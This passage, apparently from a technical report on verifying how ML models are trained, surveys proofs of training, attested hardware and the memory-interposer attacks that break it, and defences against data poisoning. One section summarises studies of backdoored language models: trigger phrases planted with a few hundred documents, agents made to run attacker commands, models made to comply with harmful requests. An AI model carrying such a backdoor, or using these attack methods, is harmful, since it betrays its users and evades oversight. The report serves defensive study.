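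*VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) lets a third party check a model without access to the samples. The data owner signs each sample with a secret key and combines the signatures into one short signature. The company returns the model with its error on the training data and its error after one more round of training. It also sends a digest g^x of every number x in the dataset, where g is a public base. The checker uses the combined signature to verify the digests, then uses the digests to verify both errors. If the errors are almost equal, the model has stopped improving.

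The proof covers only these last two rounds. The company could have reached the final weights in any way, for instance by training on additional samples, as long as one more round on the genuine data barely changes the error. In tests on small networks, the proof never exceeded 25 megabytes.

The digests also protect the samples poorly. Like the bare hash of a label, they contain no random number, so the checker can recover every label and pixel by trying the possible values.

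### Proving every update

Garg and colleagues proved a complete training run for logistic regression, a linear model whose score is converted to a value between 0 and 1. The trainer splits the data into shares for several imaginary parties, runs the whole multiparty computation on its own computer, and commits to a record of what each party did. The checker then inspects some of the parties, chosen at random. Their shares reveal nothing about the data, and a false result requires an inconsistency that the checker will probably find. This method handles rounding well, but its proofs are as long as the computation, so Garg and colleagues replaced much of each party's record with a short proof.

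*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system for image networks. Kaizen proves each update with sum-check and combines the proofs as training goes on, so the final proof covers every update but is no longer than the proof of a single update.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) freeze the weights of a public language model and train only small matrices added to it. Their proof covers every update to these matrices and ties the updates to a committed dataset.

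| What the trainer proves | Trainer's time | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, 262,144 records with 1,024 features | 70 minutes in total | under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| image network, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per update | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| matrices added to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per update | 4 to 6 MB | under 0.2 seconds |

Without a proof, training the logistic regression takes about one second. The 70 minutes for the proof exclude a preparatory phase that Garg and colleagues didn't time. Most of the 70 minutes goes to checking the data, and the trainer can reuse those checks when training another model on the same records. The rest takes under nine minutes.

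At Kaizen's speed, one pass through a million images would take about 21 months, because each update uses only 16 images. Kaizen's test images were also much smaller than CT slices. Today, a hospital can get a publicly verifiable proof of every update for a simple model, but hardly for a large image network.

### Checking finished trees

Much medical data comes in tables, and many people use XGBoost for tables. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a set of trees is exactly what XGBoost produces from a committed dataset, using a keyed proof based on VOLE.

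The proof starts from the finished trees instead of repeating the search for the best ones. It sends every record down to its leaf, adds up the statistics from the leaves to the root, and confirms that each branch uses the best available split. Checking the trees this way is as strict as repeating the training, because only the correct trees pass. The trainer can also prove many trees in parallel, although XGBoost has to build them one after another.

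On one processor thread and a fast network, the proof for 100 trees trained on 569 breast-cancer records took 19 minutes and used 52 gigabytes of traffic. For 30,000 credit-card customers, it took 22 minutes and used 61 gigabytes, so the number of records has little effect.

Melissaris and colleagues also compared the keyed approach with Sparrow, a publicly verifiable system for a simpler kind of tree model. The keyed proof took 26 minutes with 262,144 records and 5.5 minutes with 16,384, while Sparrow took 155 and 18 minutes. A company with a single customer would probably prefer the keyed proof, but it would have to repeat that proof for each customer. With more than about six customers, it would save computing time by using Sparrow once.

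### A dataset link or a test score

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proves that an answer comes from a large language model whose committed weights are tied to an authorised dataset, but it doesn't prove any training steps. The paper describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to that dataset. But a company that also trained on other samples could presumably still tie its weights to the approved set. Proving and checking together take less than four seconds for models with up to 8 billion parameters.

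Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, leave training out of the proof altogether, although the name refers to a proof of training. They prove only the finished model's score on test data:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them.
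4. The trainer proves the score without revealing the weights.

For 512-token texts, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

The figures for verifiable fine-tuning look surprisingly good next to these times. Proving a fine-tuning update took at most 31 seconds, even though each update involves a forward and a backward pass over 2,048 tokens. The two sets of results are compatible only if Akgül and colleagues used much smaller models or faster hardware, or proved less of the calculation. Their paper also has long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so it is weaker evidence than the work on Kaizen.

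A proven score can't show which samples the company used. Like any accuracy figure, it can also hide a model's failure on a rare cancer unless the auditor chooses enough cases of that cancer.

### Looking up individual records

Suppose a bank has licensed customer records to a credit-scoring firm and, after a data breach, suspects the firm of training on records it had no right to use. Showing the records to an auditor could itself breach data-protection law. For this case, Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines a proof of training with a lookup for each sample:

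1. Before training, the bank places its records in a tree with 128 levels and publishes the root. A commitment to each record determines its position in the tree.
2. The firm publishes a commitment to every sample in its training set.
3. The firm trains a linear or logistic regression and proves each update.
4. The bank looks up each of the firm's commitments and gives the auditor a proof that the record is in the tree or that it isn't.

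The auditor sees no records and learns nothing about the tree beyond the answer to each lookup. A hospital could use the same method to enforce consent by building the tree from the scans it has permission to share and requiring every training sample to be in it.

The lookup finds only exact matches. If the firm changes an amount by one cent, the commitment changes and the record appears absent. This is the right result for enforcing consent, because an altered scan should fail. But a firm that has stolen records could avoid detection by rounding the amounts.

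Sharma identifies a more serious gap that lets the firm train on stolen records and submit harmless ones for the lookup. The proof of training uses one commitment for each column of the table, such as all the credit limits, while the lookup uses one for each row, and nothing checks that the rows and columns come from the same table. Sharma proposes comparing the two sets of commitments at a random point, much as Arc compares a dataset with its commitment, but has not implemented this.

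The firm took about three seconds to prove an update on 256 records of 23 features each, and the auditor took half a second to check it. Sharma estimates that proving 100 updates on 30,000 records would take about ten hours. The answers for those records would add 600 megabytes, at 20 kilobytes per lookup.

The scheme also needs a trusted setup. The prototype generates its secret from a fixed seed, so anyone who knows the seed can forge proofs. Sharma recommends that a real deployment have several parties generate the secret jointly, so that none of them learns it.

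### Rounding inside a proof

As with SPDZ, the trainer has to scale and round fractions, which takes time even before it proves anything. Garg and colleagues' training run went from one second to 11.5 seconds when done in the arithmetic their proof requires.

Each rounding step also needs its own proof, and it is easy to leave a loophole. Suppose the company has to prove that 20 divided by 6, rounded down, is 3. It shows that 20 = 3 × 6 + 2 and that the remainder is between 0 and 5. But if the proof uses arithmetic modulo 101, 20 × 6 + 1 = 121 also equals 20, so the company could claim that the answer is 20 with a remainder of 1. The proof must therefore also show that the answer is too small for the multiplication to wrap around. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps of this kind in earlier proofs. In XGBoost, a cheating trainer could use a wrap-around to pass off an inferior split as the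 best one.

Functions that aren't made of additions and multiplications need a substitute. For the squeezing function in logistic regression, Zhao and colleagues use −0.004x³ + 0.197x + 0.5. At x = 5 this gives 0.985, close to the correct 0.993. Sharma uses x/4 − x³/48 + 1/2, which gives −0.85 at the same point, although the result should lie between 0 and 1. A proof of training would confirm that the trainer calculated the substitute correctly, even if the substitute is inaccurate. The hospital therefore has to test the declared algorithm's accuracy before it accepts a proof about it. ZKBoost's whole-number version of XGBoost stayed within one percentage point of the standard version's accuracy in every test.

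*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) describes proofs in which both sides work with rounded numbers. Such a proof shows that the trainer's result is close to the exact one, not that the trainer followed a particular rounding rule. An honest trainer's proof always passes if the error is at most Δ₀, and a false claim almost always fails if the error exceeds a larger limit, Δ. If the error is between the two limits, the proof may pass or fail.

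A cheater's error can shrink during the proof. In the sum-check example, the company claimed 18 instead of 17 and sent 8 + 2a instead of 8 + a, so after the random question its claim was off by a. Modulo 101, any nonzero error counts as wrong. With fractions, a might be 0.1, which would reduce the error from 1 to 0.1, and after a few more rounds the error could fall within the tolerance.

Bitan and colleagues solved this problem for a single sum-check earlier in 2026. Das and colleagues extend the solution to calculations with many layers. They draw the random questions from the complex numbers of length 1, which would leave the error in this example at its full size. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check, so that a large error at the start will probably stay above them at every step.

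This would suit training better than spot checks that allow a small deviation at every step, because it limits the error in the final result, so small deviations can't add up unnoticed. But the work is theoretical and includes no timings. The number of digits Das and colleagues' proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the calculation, and every training update adds layers.

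## What is gained by giving keys only to attested hardware?

Proving every update is still too slow for a large image network, and spot checks can miss a change to a few steps. With a trusted execution environment, the hospital approves a training program in advance, and the processor in the company's data centre stops anyone, including the company, from reading or altering that program while it runs. Training takes far less time than with a divided key or a proof. But the hospital has to trust the chip's maker, and since 2025 researchers have defeated this kind of protection with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars.

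An enclave, such as one made with Intel's SGX, is this kind of environment for a single program. Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

### From a measurement to a key

Each processor has an attestation key, and its maker issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The hospital relies on this certificate when it decides whether to release the key to its scans:

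1. The hospital encrypts the scans and labels with AES-GCM and uploads them to the company's storage. The company can't read them or forge their tags.
2. The company starts the training program in a protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the initial contents of the machine's memory, and this hash is called the measurement.
3. The program picks a secret number for a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The processor signs an attestation that contains the measurement, the program's public number and a random challenge from the hospital. The challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.
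4. The hospital checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with the one it expects for the program it approved.
5. If they match, the hospital completes the exchange and sends the dataset key, encrypted with the shared secret.
6. The program loads the scans, checks each tag inside the protected memory and rejects any scan that fails.

The signature covers the program's public number, so an adversary can't substitute its own number, as in the earlier attack on Diffie-Hellman. This step has been difficult to get right in real systems. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection. With all seven, a client could check a genuine environment and still encrypt its data for a different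 machine.

Unlike in the common-key arrangement, the company never gets the key, and the same program checks the tags and trains the model. If the tags cover the labels and the other fields listed earlier, the program can detect all five kinds of tampering. It then tags the trained model with another key derived from the shared secret, so the hospital can check that tag to confirm that the approved program produced the model. The company can still stop the program at any time.

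### What the measurement covers

An enclave's measurement covers all the code and data loaded at the start. The measurement of a virtual machine usually covers only the firmware, a small program that loads everything else (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024, *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*). The company could therefore start the correct firmware and have it load an altered operating system.

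Their system, Citadel++, prevents this with a chain of hashes. The firmware contains the expected hashes of the operating system's core and start-up files, and checks the files against them before loading anything. The program files come with a hash tree, like the Merkle tree over the scans, and the operating system checks each block against the root when reading it. The root is part of a policy file whose hash appears in the attestation, so one signature covers all of this software.

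Someone who logs in after attestation could still change the program, so Citadel++ removes the usual ways of logging in. In August 2026, the research organisation MITRE and two companies were seeking comments on a framework for continuously attesting running systems. According to Business Wire's *MITRE, Fr0ntierX and Invary Release the Public Review Draft of the Framework*, it also covers graphics processors and the integrity of models.

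### CalTrain keeps the first layers in an enclave

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* describes an early system of this kind. Its enclave's tag check also rejects data from anyone who hasn't registered a key. SGX enclaves at the time had only 128 megabytes of protected memory and couldn't use a graphics processor, so CalTrain runs only the first layers of the network inside the enclave.

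Its designers decided how many layers to put in the enclave by testing whether each layer's output still resembled the training image. In an 18-layer network for small photographs, the outputs of the first three layers still revealed the images, so they put four layers in the enclave. This added 8.1% to the training time. Across the divisions they tried, the overhead ranged from 6% to 22%. The unprotected training they used for comparison apparently also ran on an ordinary processor, so the slowdown relative to a graphics processor would be much larger. The designers skipped attestation in the prototype because of a licensing problem with Intel and assumed that it had already taken place.

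CalTrain hides the images better than it protects the training. The last layers, where training compares the model's answer with the label, run outside the enclave, and participants send their labels unencrypted. A dishonest company could therefore change a label from "malignant" to "benign" after every tag had passed. The paper covers participants who supply bad data and a company that wants to read the images, but not a company that tampers with the training.

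### From a wrong answer to a contributor

For each training sample, CalTrain also records the label, the contributor, a hash and a list of numbers that the finished model computes from the sample just before giving its answer. Samples that the model processes in similar ways have similar lists. If the model later misclassifies a scan, an investigator computes the list for that scan and searches for the closest training samples with the same label as the wrong answer. The investigator then asks the contributors of those samples for the originals and uses the hashes to confirm that they match the samples used in training.

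The designers tested this on a face-recognition model that attackers had altered so that a small stamp in the corner of any photograph made the model identify it as one particular actor. For a stamped photograph of a film director, all nine of the closest training samples were poisoned. For a stamped photograph of an actress, the closest nine also included three mislabelled pictures unrelated to the attack. The designers then checked the actor's 1,000 pictures in the original public dataset and found that 24.3% were clearly mislabelled.

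A close match suggests which samples caused the error but doesn't prove it. The method also depends on contributors keeping their data and agreeing to hand it over.

### The key service in Citadel++

In CalTrain, each participant sends their key directly to the enclave. Citadel++ instead uses a key service, so the hospital doesn't have to be online when training starts. The service runs in its own protected virtual machine. The hospital checks the service's attestation, then gives it the dataset key and a description of the agreed training run. When a training machine requests the key, the service checks that machine's attestation and compares its settings with the description. If both checks pass, the service releases the key and deletes its own copy.

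Chen and colleagues included the deletion to protect patients' privacy, since each additional run could reveal more about them. The deletion also prevents the company from training twenty models with different random numbers and returning the one that suits it best. After a crash, however, the hospital would presumably have to supply the key again.

Citadel++ also lets the company keep its model and training code secret. The system runs this code in a sandbox with no network access and a fresh file system for every training step, so the code can't leak the scans. But the hospital can't check whether secret code uses all the scans or the right labels. A hospital worried about tampering should insist on reading the training code before releasing the key.

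For batches of 64 samples, the sandbox lengthened a training step by 3.6% for a language model, 8.8% for a small image network and 44.3% for a tiny network that recognises digits. These figures compare two set-ups on protected hardware, so they exclude the overhead of the hardware itself. Overall, Citadel++ took about as long per step as federated learning without hardware protection, and was up to 543 times faster than Pencil, which relies on cryptography instead.

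### Several graphics processors

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor with a confidential mode. With batches of 128, computing the updates was about 16 times as fast as on 12 virtual processor cores, and applying them was about 32 times as fast. They didn't time an unprotected H100, so the results don't measure how much the confidential mode slows training.

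One limit is the connection between the virtual machine and the graphics processor, which carries only about 8 gigabytes per second because both ends have to encrypt and decrypt the traffic. That is enough for about 15,000 CT slices per second, but exchanging weights is a bigger problem. An update for VGG16, which has 138 million four-byte weights, takes 0.07 seconds to cross the connection. Sending an update out and new weights back after every batch of 32 scans would add more than an hour to each pass through a million scans.

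Their cluster had five virtual machines with one H100 each.

| Part of the run | Protection |
|---|---|
| datasets, code and models in storage | encrypted with their owners' keys |
| memory of each virtual machine | encrypted and isolated by the processor |
| traffic between a virtual machine and its H100 | encrypted |
| calculation on the H100 | isolated by its confidential mode |
| updates sent between virtual machines | encrypted by Citadel++'s own code |
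| scheduling and storage services | none, so their operator can delay or stop the run |

Large training runs often use direct links between the graphics processors in one machine. Citadel++ used only one graphics processor per virtual machine, so it didn't test these links. Hardware models differ in whether they encrypt the links, so the hospital would have to check before approving a run that uses them.

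### What the hospital has to trust

The hospital now depends on four things:

- The chip makers must have built the isolation correctly. With a graphics processor there may be two makers, and CENSUS, a security company that studied joint attestation of Intel processors and H100s, found that outsiders can't independently verify some of the firmware.
- The attestation keys must stay secret.
- The measured program must do what the hospital thinks it does. An attestation for a program with a bug is just as valid as one for a correct program.
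- The key service must apply the agreed rules. In Citadel++ the service runs in the same kind of protected machine as the training, so a flaw in that hardware could expose both.

### Attacks through the memory slot

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, so it encrypts the data before sending it there. On the servers that researchers attacked in 2025, the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value. An attacker can exploit this with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

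KU Leuven in Belgium announced one such attack, Battering RAM, in September 2025. Researchers there and in Birmingham built an interposer for less than 50 euros that redirects memory accesses, and used it against both Intel and AMD servers. On Intel's SGX, it let them read and change protected memory. WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the equipment at less than 1,000 dollars, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes.

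Both attacks worked only on an older type of memory, DDR4. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an attack from October 2025 that extended the method to DDR5, which the latest servers use. They took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, again for less than 1,000 dollars, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. The attack requires brief physical access and control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), both of which a cloud company has on its own servers.

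The attackers got the key by watching the processor sign something. Each signature uses a fresh secret number k, which the processor works through a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry for each group of bits. Because each entry always has the same encrypted form, the attackers could see which entries the processor read and work out k, which gave them the key.

Knowing k is enough to find the signing key d. In simplified form, the signature contains public numbers r and s with

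s = (h + rd) / k mod p

where h is the hash of the message. With p = 101, d = 17, k = 5, h = 20 and r = 6, the sum h + rd is 122, or 21 modulo 101, and dividing by 5 gives s = 85. An attacker who has learned that k is 5 computes 85 × 5 = 425, which is 21, and subtracts 20 to get 1. Dividing by 6 gives 17, the key.

### How the makers replied

Intel called Battering RAM and WireTap out of scope because its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy and no integrity protection against someone with physical access. It suggested a stronger memory mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD likewise excludes physical attacks in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no countermeasures to TEE.fail. Both makers leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre, which in the hospital's case is the company the hospital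 wants to check.

Attacks have continued in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a 159-dollar interposer that makes the memory ignore selected writes. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, so this is a replay attack inside the computer. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to give their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false measurement, so they didn't need to steal a key. Intel and AMD again replied that they don't promise to prevent physical attacks, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

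That reply doesn't cover attacks that use only software. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected messages inside AMD processors so that the security coprocessor didn't set up the memory protection properly. They could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack with the same results. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a cloud company that controls the server's software, so it should have stopped both attacks.

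### Why one stolen key is enough

The hospital can't see the machine, so it relies on an attestation. A thief with a genuine attestation key can sign one that contains the approved measurement and the thief's own public number, and the hospital then sends the thief the dataset key. If the thief is the company, it can decrypt the scans, relabel 48 of them, train on an ordinary server and tag the model correctly, so all of the hospital's checks pass.

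If the hospital accepts any genuine Intel processor, a key stolen from any such processor is enough to forge an attestation, even if that processor isn't in the company's own servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that the TEE.fail researchers signed an attestation containing nonsensical measurements and that it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel can revoke a key's certificate, but only after somebody notices the theft.

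Attestations from two chips can also come from two different computers. Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, which let them pass the check for confidential computing while running programs without any protection.

Some services reportedly now verify where a machine is located or accept only listed processors. This stops an outsider with a key from an unlisted machine, but not the company if the listed processors are in its own building. The hospital could require the company to run its program in another firm's data centre, but it would then have to trust that firm's staff. The hospital could also repeat a few secretly chosen steps on its own computer, a check that doesn't depend on an attestation key.

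### Splitting the key service

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on one key service could split the dataset key among three operators so that any two can release it. Each operator would check the attestation separately before sending its share to the training program. In the earlier Shamir example, the key is 42 and the shares are 75, 7 and 40.

The scans' tags would also expose a false share, which secret sharing alone can't do. Suppose the third operator sends 41 instead of 40. The program gets 42 from the first two shares, 92 from the first and third, and 40 from the last two. Only 42 produces valid tags on the scans, so the program can continue and identify the operator that sent the wrong number.

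Giving several operators a complete copy of the key would make theft more likely, because an attacker would need to break into only one of them. Secret, a blockchain network for confidential contracts, stores the same master key in an enclave on every validator, a computer that helps run the network. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. If each of three operators independently had a 5% chance of a break-in, an attacker would have a 14% chance of getting a key that all three held in full, but a 0.7% chance if the key were split so that two of three shares were required.

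However, if all three operators apply the same test, a forged attestation would deceive all of them, so dividing the key doesn't help against a stolen attestation key. They could apply different tests, with one accepting only listed processors, for example, and another requiring proof of the machine's location.

Once two operators release their shares, the training machine holds the complete key, so an attacker who breaks into it gets both the key and the scans. Preventing this would require keeping the scans in shares throughout training, perhaps on protected machines from different makers. An attacker would then have to break into more than one machine, but training would be as slow as with any other divided key.

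## Does a secret key help if samples were poisoned before they were authenticated?

Attested hardware, like the other arrangements, protects a scan only after the hospital tags it. If a hospital employee changes a label from "malignant" to "benign" before then, the false label gets a valid tag no matter which key the hospital uses.

The hospital has to examine the samples themselves to find source poisoning. A secret can still help if it hides from the attacker how the hospital will test the samples or which ones it will use. How much it helps depends partly on how many harmful samples an attack needs.

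### An attack with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), measured this for language models. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

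Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. This was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

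The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from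 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the finding applies only to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents.

### What the 2026 studies add

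In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning only the pretraining text, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived the clean training, so a trigger could still make the agent run an attacker's command. In the largest model, the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% in the smallest. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since after pretraining the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and a clean one 58.3%.

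However, this took 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 short documents. In a single run with a different kind of trigger and 2,500 documents, the trigger worked for only 1.4% of the prompts. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but these results don't suggest that so few could plant a dangerous action that survives all of training.

An attack's success also depends on which samples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only the choice of poisoned examples, keeping their number, the model and the trigger fixed, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. An attacker who chooses well may therefore need fewer samples than tests with random choices suggest.

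Researchers also disagree about whether larger models keep more of the poison's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* planted a preference for one company over its rival and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more, but they tested bigger models than the propaganda study did and planted a command instead of a preference. The propaganda study also estimated that planted comments could get into about 0.13% of the documents in a web crawl after the usual filtering. Rewriting the training text by machine removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

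The poisoned share does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text as the share ε grows. They found that this damage is roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They didn't test backdoors. A share of 0.00016% would probably do too little general damage for anyone to notice, even if it planted a working backdoor.

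### Testing a batch with secret polynomials

If the hospital has some scans it trusts, it can test whether a new batch looks similar. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard method, compares every value in one set with every value in the other. If the sets come from the same source, a value from the first set should be larger in about half the pairs. The test produces a p-value, the probability that two sets from the same source would differ at least this much by chance, so a p-value near zero is suspicious.

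An attacker who knows the test can get around it. In *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) drew a million genuine values from a bell curve around zero and a million false values that were all either −15 or 15. The test found no significant difference between these very different sets (p = 0.99). Half the false values lie below practically all the genuine ones and half lie above, so when the test pairs a value from each set, each set has the larger value about half the time.

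Suppose the genuine values are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the false ones are −5, −5, 5 and 5. A genuine value is larger than a false one in 8 of the 16 pairs, exactly half, so the test misses the false values. If the hospital squares all the values first, the genuine ones become 4, 1, 1 and 4 and the false ones all become 25. A genuine value is then never larger, and the test detects the false values.

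Squaring works only if the attacker doesn't expect it. The false values −5, −0.1, 0.1 and 5 lose exactly half the pairs before squaring and exactly half afterwards. Cheng and colleagues therefore use secret random polynomials as the key:

1. The checker draws nine random polynomials of degree up to 4.
2. It applies each polynomial to all the values in both sets and runs the Mann–Whitney test on the results.
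3. It combines the nine p-values with Stouffer's method, which converts each one into a number of standard deviations, adds these up and divides by the square root of nine.
4. It rejects the batch if the combined p-value is close to zero, and draws new polynomials for the next batch.

For example, nine p-values of 0.1 combine to about 0.00006. This figure is exact only if the tests are independent, and these nine use the same samples.

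In 1,000 simulations for each setting, with 50 samples per set, the combined p-values stayed close to zero for false values at ±3, ±2, ±1 and ±0.5. Honest batches seemed largely unaffected. For simplicity, the coefficients were all −1, 0 or 1. This gives only 39 different tests, because the constant term doesn't change which value is larger and reversing all the signs only swaps the winners. An attacker wouldn't need to guess the key and could instead look for false values that pass all 39. A real system would need a wider choice of coefficients.

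It would also need to choose the polynomials carefully. If the false values are very far from zero, an odd-degree polynomial leaves half of them at each extreme and they still pass the test, whereas an even-degree polynomial sends both halves to the same side, so they fail.

Each sample in these simulations was a single number, while a CT slice has 262,144 pixels. The hospital would have to use a test for many dimensions or reduce each scan to one or a few numbers, and an attacker could change something that those numbers don't capture. The simulated attacks also replaced the whole batch. If only one of the 50 samples is false, it can change the share of pairs won by at most two percentage points, while chance typically changes it by about six. The test would therefore almost certainly miss Dahme's 48 labels among 9,600 recordings.

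The method also needs a clean reference set, which an insider may already have poisoned. Cheng and colleagues warn that if a model keeps training while in use, an attacker who can query it may notice whether it has learned from a false sample, and so find out what gets past the secret test.

### Training on a secret selection

Secrecy can also reduce the chance that a poisoned sample enters training at all. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) consider an attacker who wants the model to misjudge one particular case, such as a certain patient's scan. The attacker can replace b of the m training samples. The learner then secretly draws k = √(m/b) samples at random and trains only on those. Each poisoned sample has a probability of k/m of being drawn, so the chance that the selection contains any poison is at most

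kb/m = √(b/m)

With 48 poisoned scans in a million, the chance is at most 0.7%. But the hospital would train on only 144 scans, far too few for a useful cancer detector. To train on 10,000 scans under the same rule, it would need 4.8 billion to choose from. If it instead drew 10,000 from its million, the bound on the risk would rise to 48%.

The guarantee applies as the dataset grows, and only if the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the total. If the attacker controls a fixed 1%, k is always 10 and the bound stays at 10%, however much data the hospital collects. Gao and colleagues prove that no general guarantee is possible against an attacker with a fixed share, even for simple linear classifiers, and the error could rise to 100%. All their guarantees also assume that some model in the chosen class would label every genuine sample correctly, which is doubtful for scans on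 which radiologists disagree.

If the attacker knows which samples the learner will draw, it can poison exactly those. Gao and colleagues offer a method for this case that doesn't depend on a secret. They split the data into many parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Suppose the attacker can't reorder the samples, so each replaced sample affects only one part. If 100 models vote 80 to 20 for "benign", the attacker must change at least 30 votes, and so replace at least 30 samples, to force a tie. The hospital can report this number with the diagnosis as a certificate. The secret selection provides no such certificate, so voting seems the better choice for a hospital that can train 100 models.

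### Checking what a dataset contains

Some datasets are harmful because they are lopsided, such as those that include hardly any women. A buyer or regulator may want to check for this without seeing the patients' data. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024), the trainer splits its data into shares between two servers. The servers count the records with a given attribute, compare the result with the required proportion, and then train the model on the same shares. Using the same shares prevents the trainer from passing the check with one dataset and training on another.

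The counting consists of additions and a comparison, but the servers must also repeat the whole training run on shares, which is slow even without protection against cheating. Duddu and colleagues consider a protocol run between the trainer and the verifier too resource-intensive if it has to withstand a cheating trainer. They instead use outside servers and assume that these follow the protocol and don't collude.

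They also reduce the number of cryptographic checks by starting with a statistical test. The verifier trains many models on data with known proportions of some group, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from a model's first layer. One of their datasets consists of hand X-rays, 20% to 80% of them from female patients. The verifier can set the threshold so that only 5% of unsuitable datasets pass, and rejected trainers can ask for the cryptographic check. Alternatively, it can set the threshold so that only 5% of suitable datasets fail, and cryptographically check a random selection of the accepted trainers. If five of 100 accepted trainers had unsuitable data, checking 20 would have a 68% chance of catching at least one.

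Duddu and colleagues suggest checking that the securely trained model is the same as the trainer's own by sending arbitrary inputs to both and comparing the answers. A backdoored model would pass, because it behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. Poisoning is also hard to detect from the proportions. Changing 48 diagnoses leaves the share of women unchanged, and in a million scans it changes the share labelled "malignant" by less than 0.005 percentage points.

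### Marks on data that its owner altered

Artists and companies sometimes poison their own pictures on purpose, making small changes so that a model trained on unauthorised copies performs badly. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) propose a way for owners to warn authorised users, who might otherwise train on the altered pictures by mistake.

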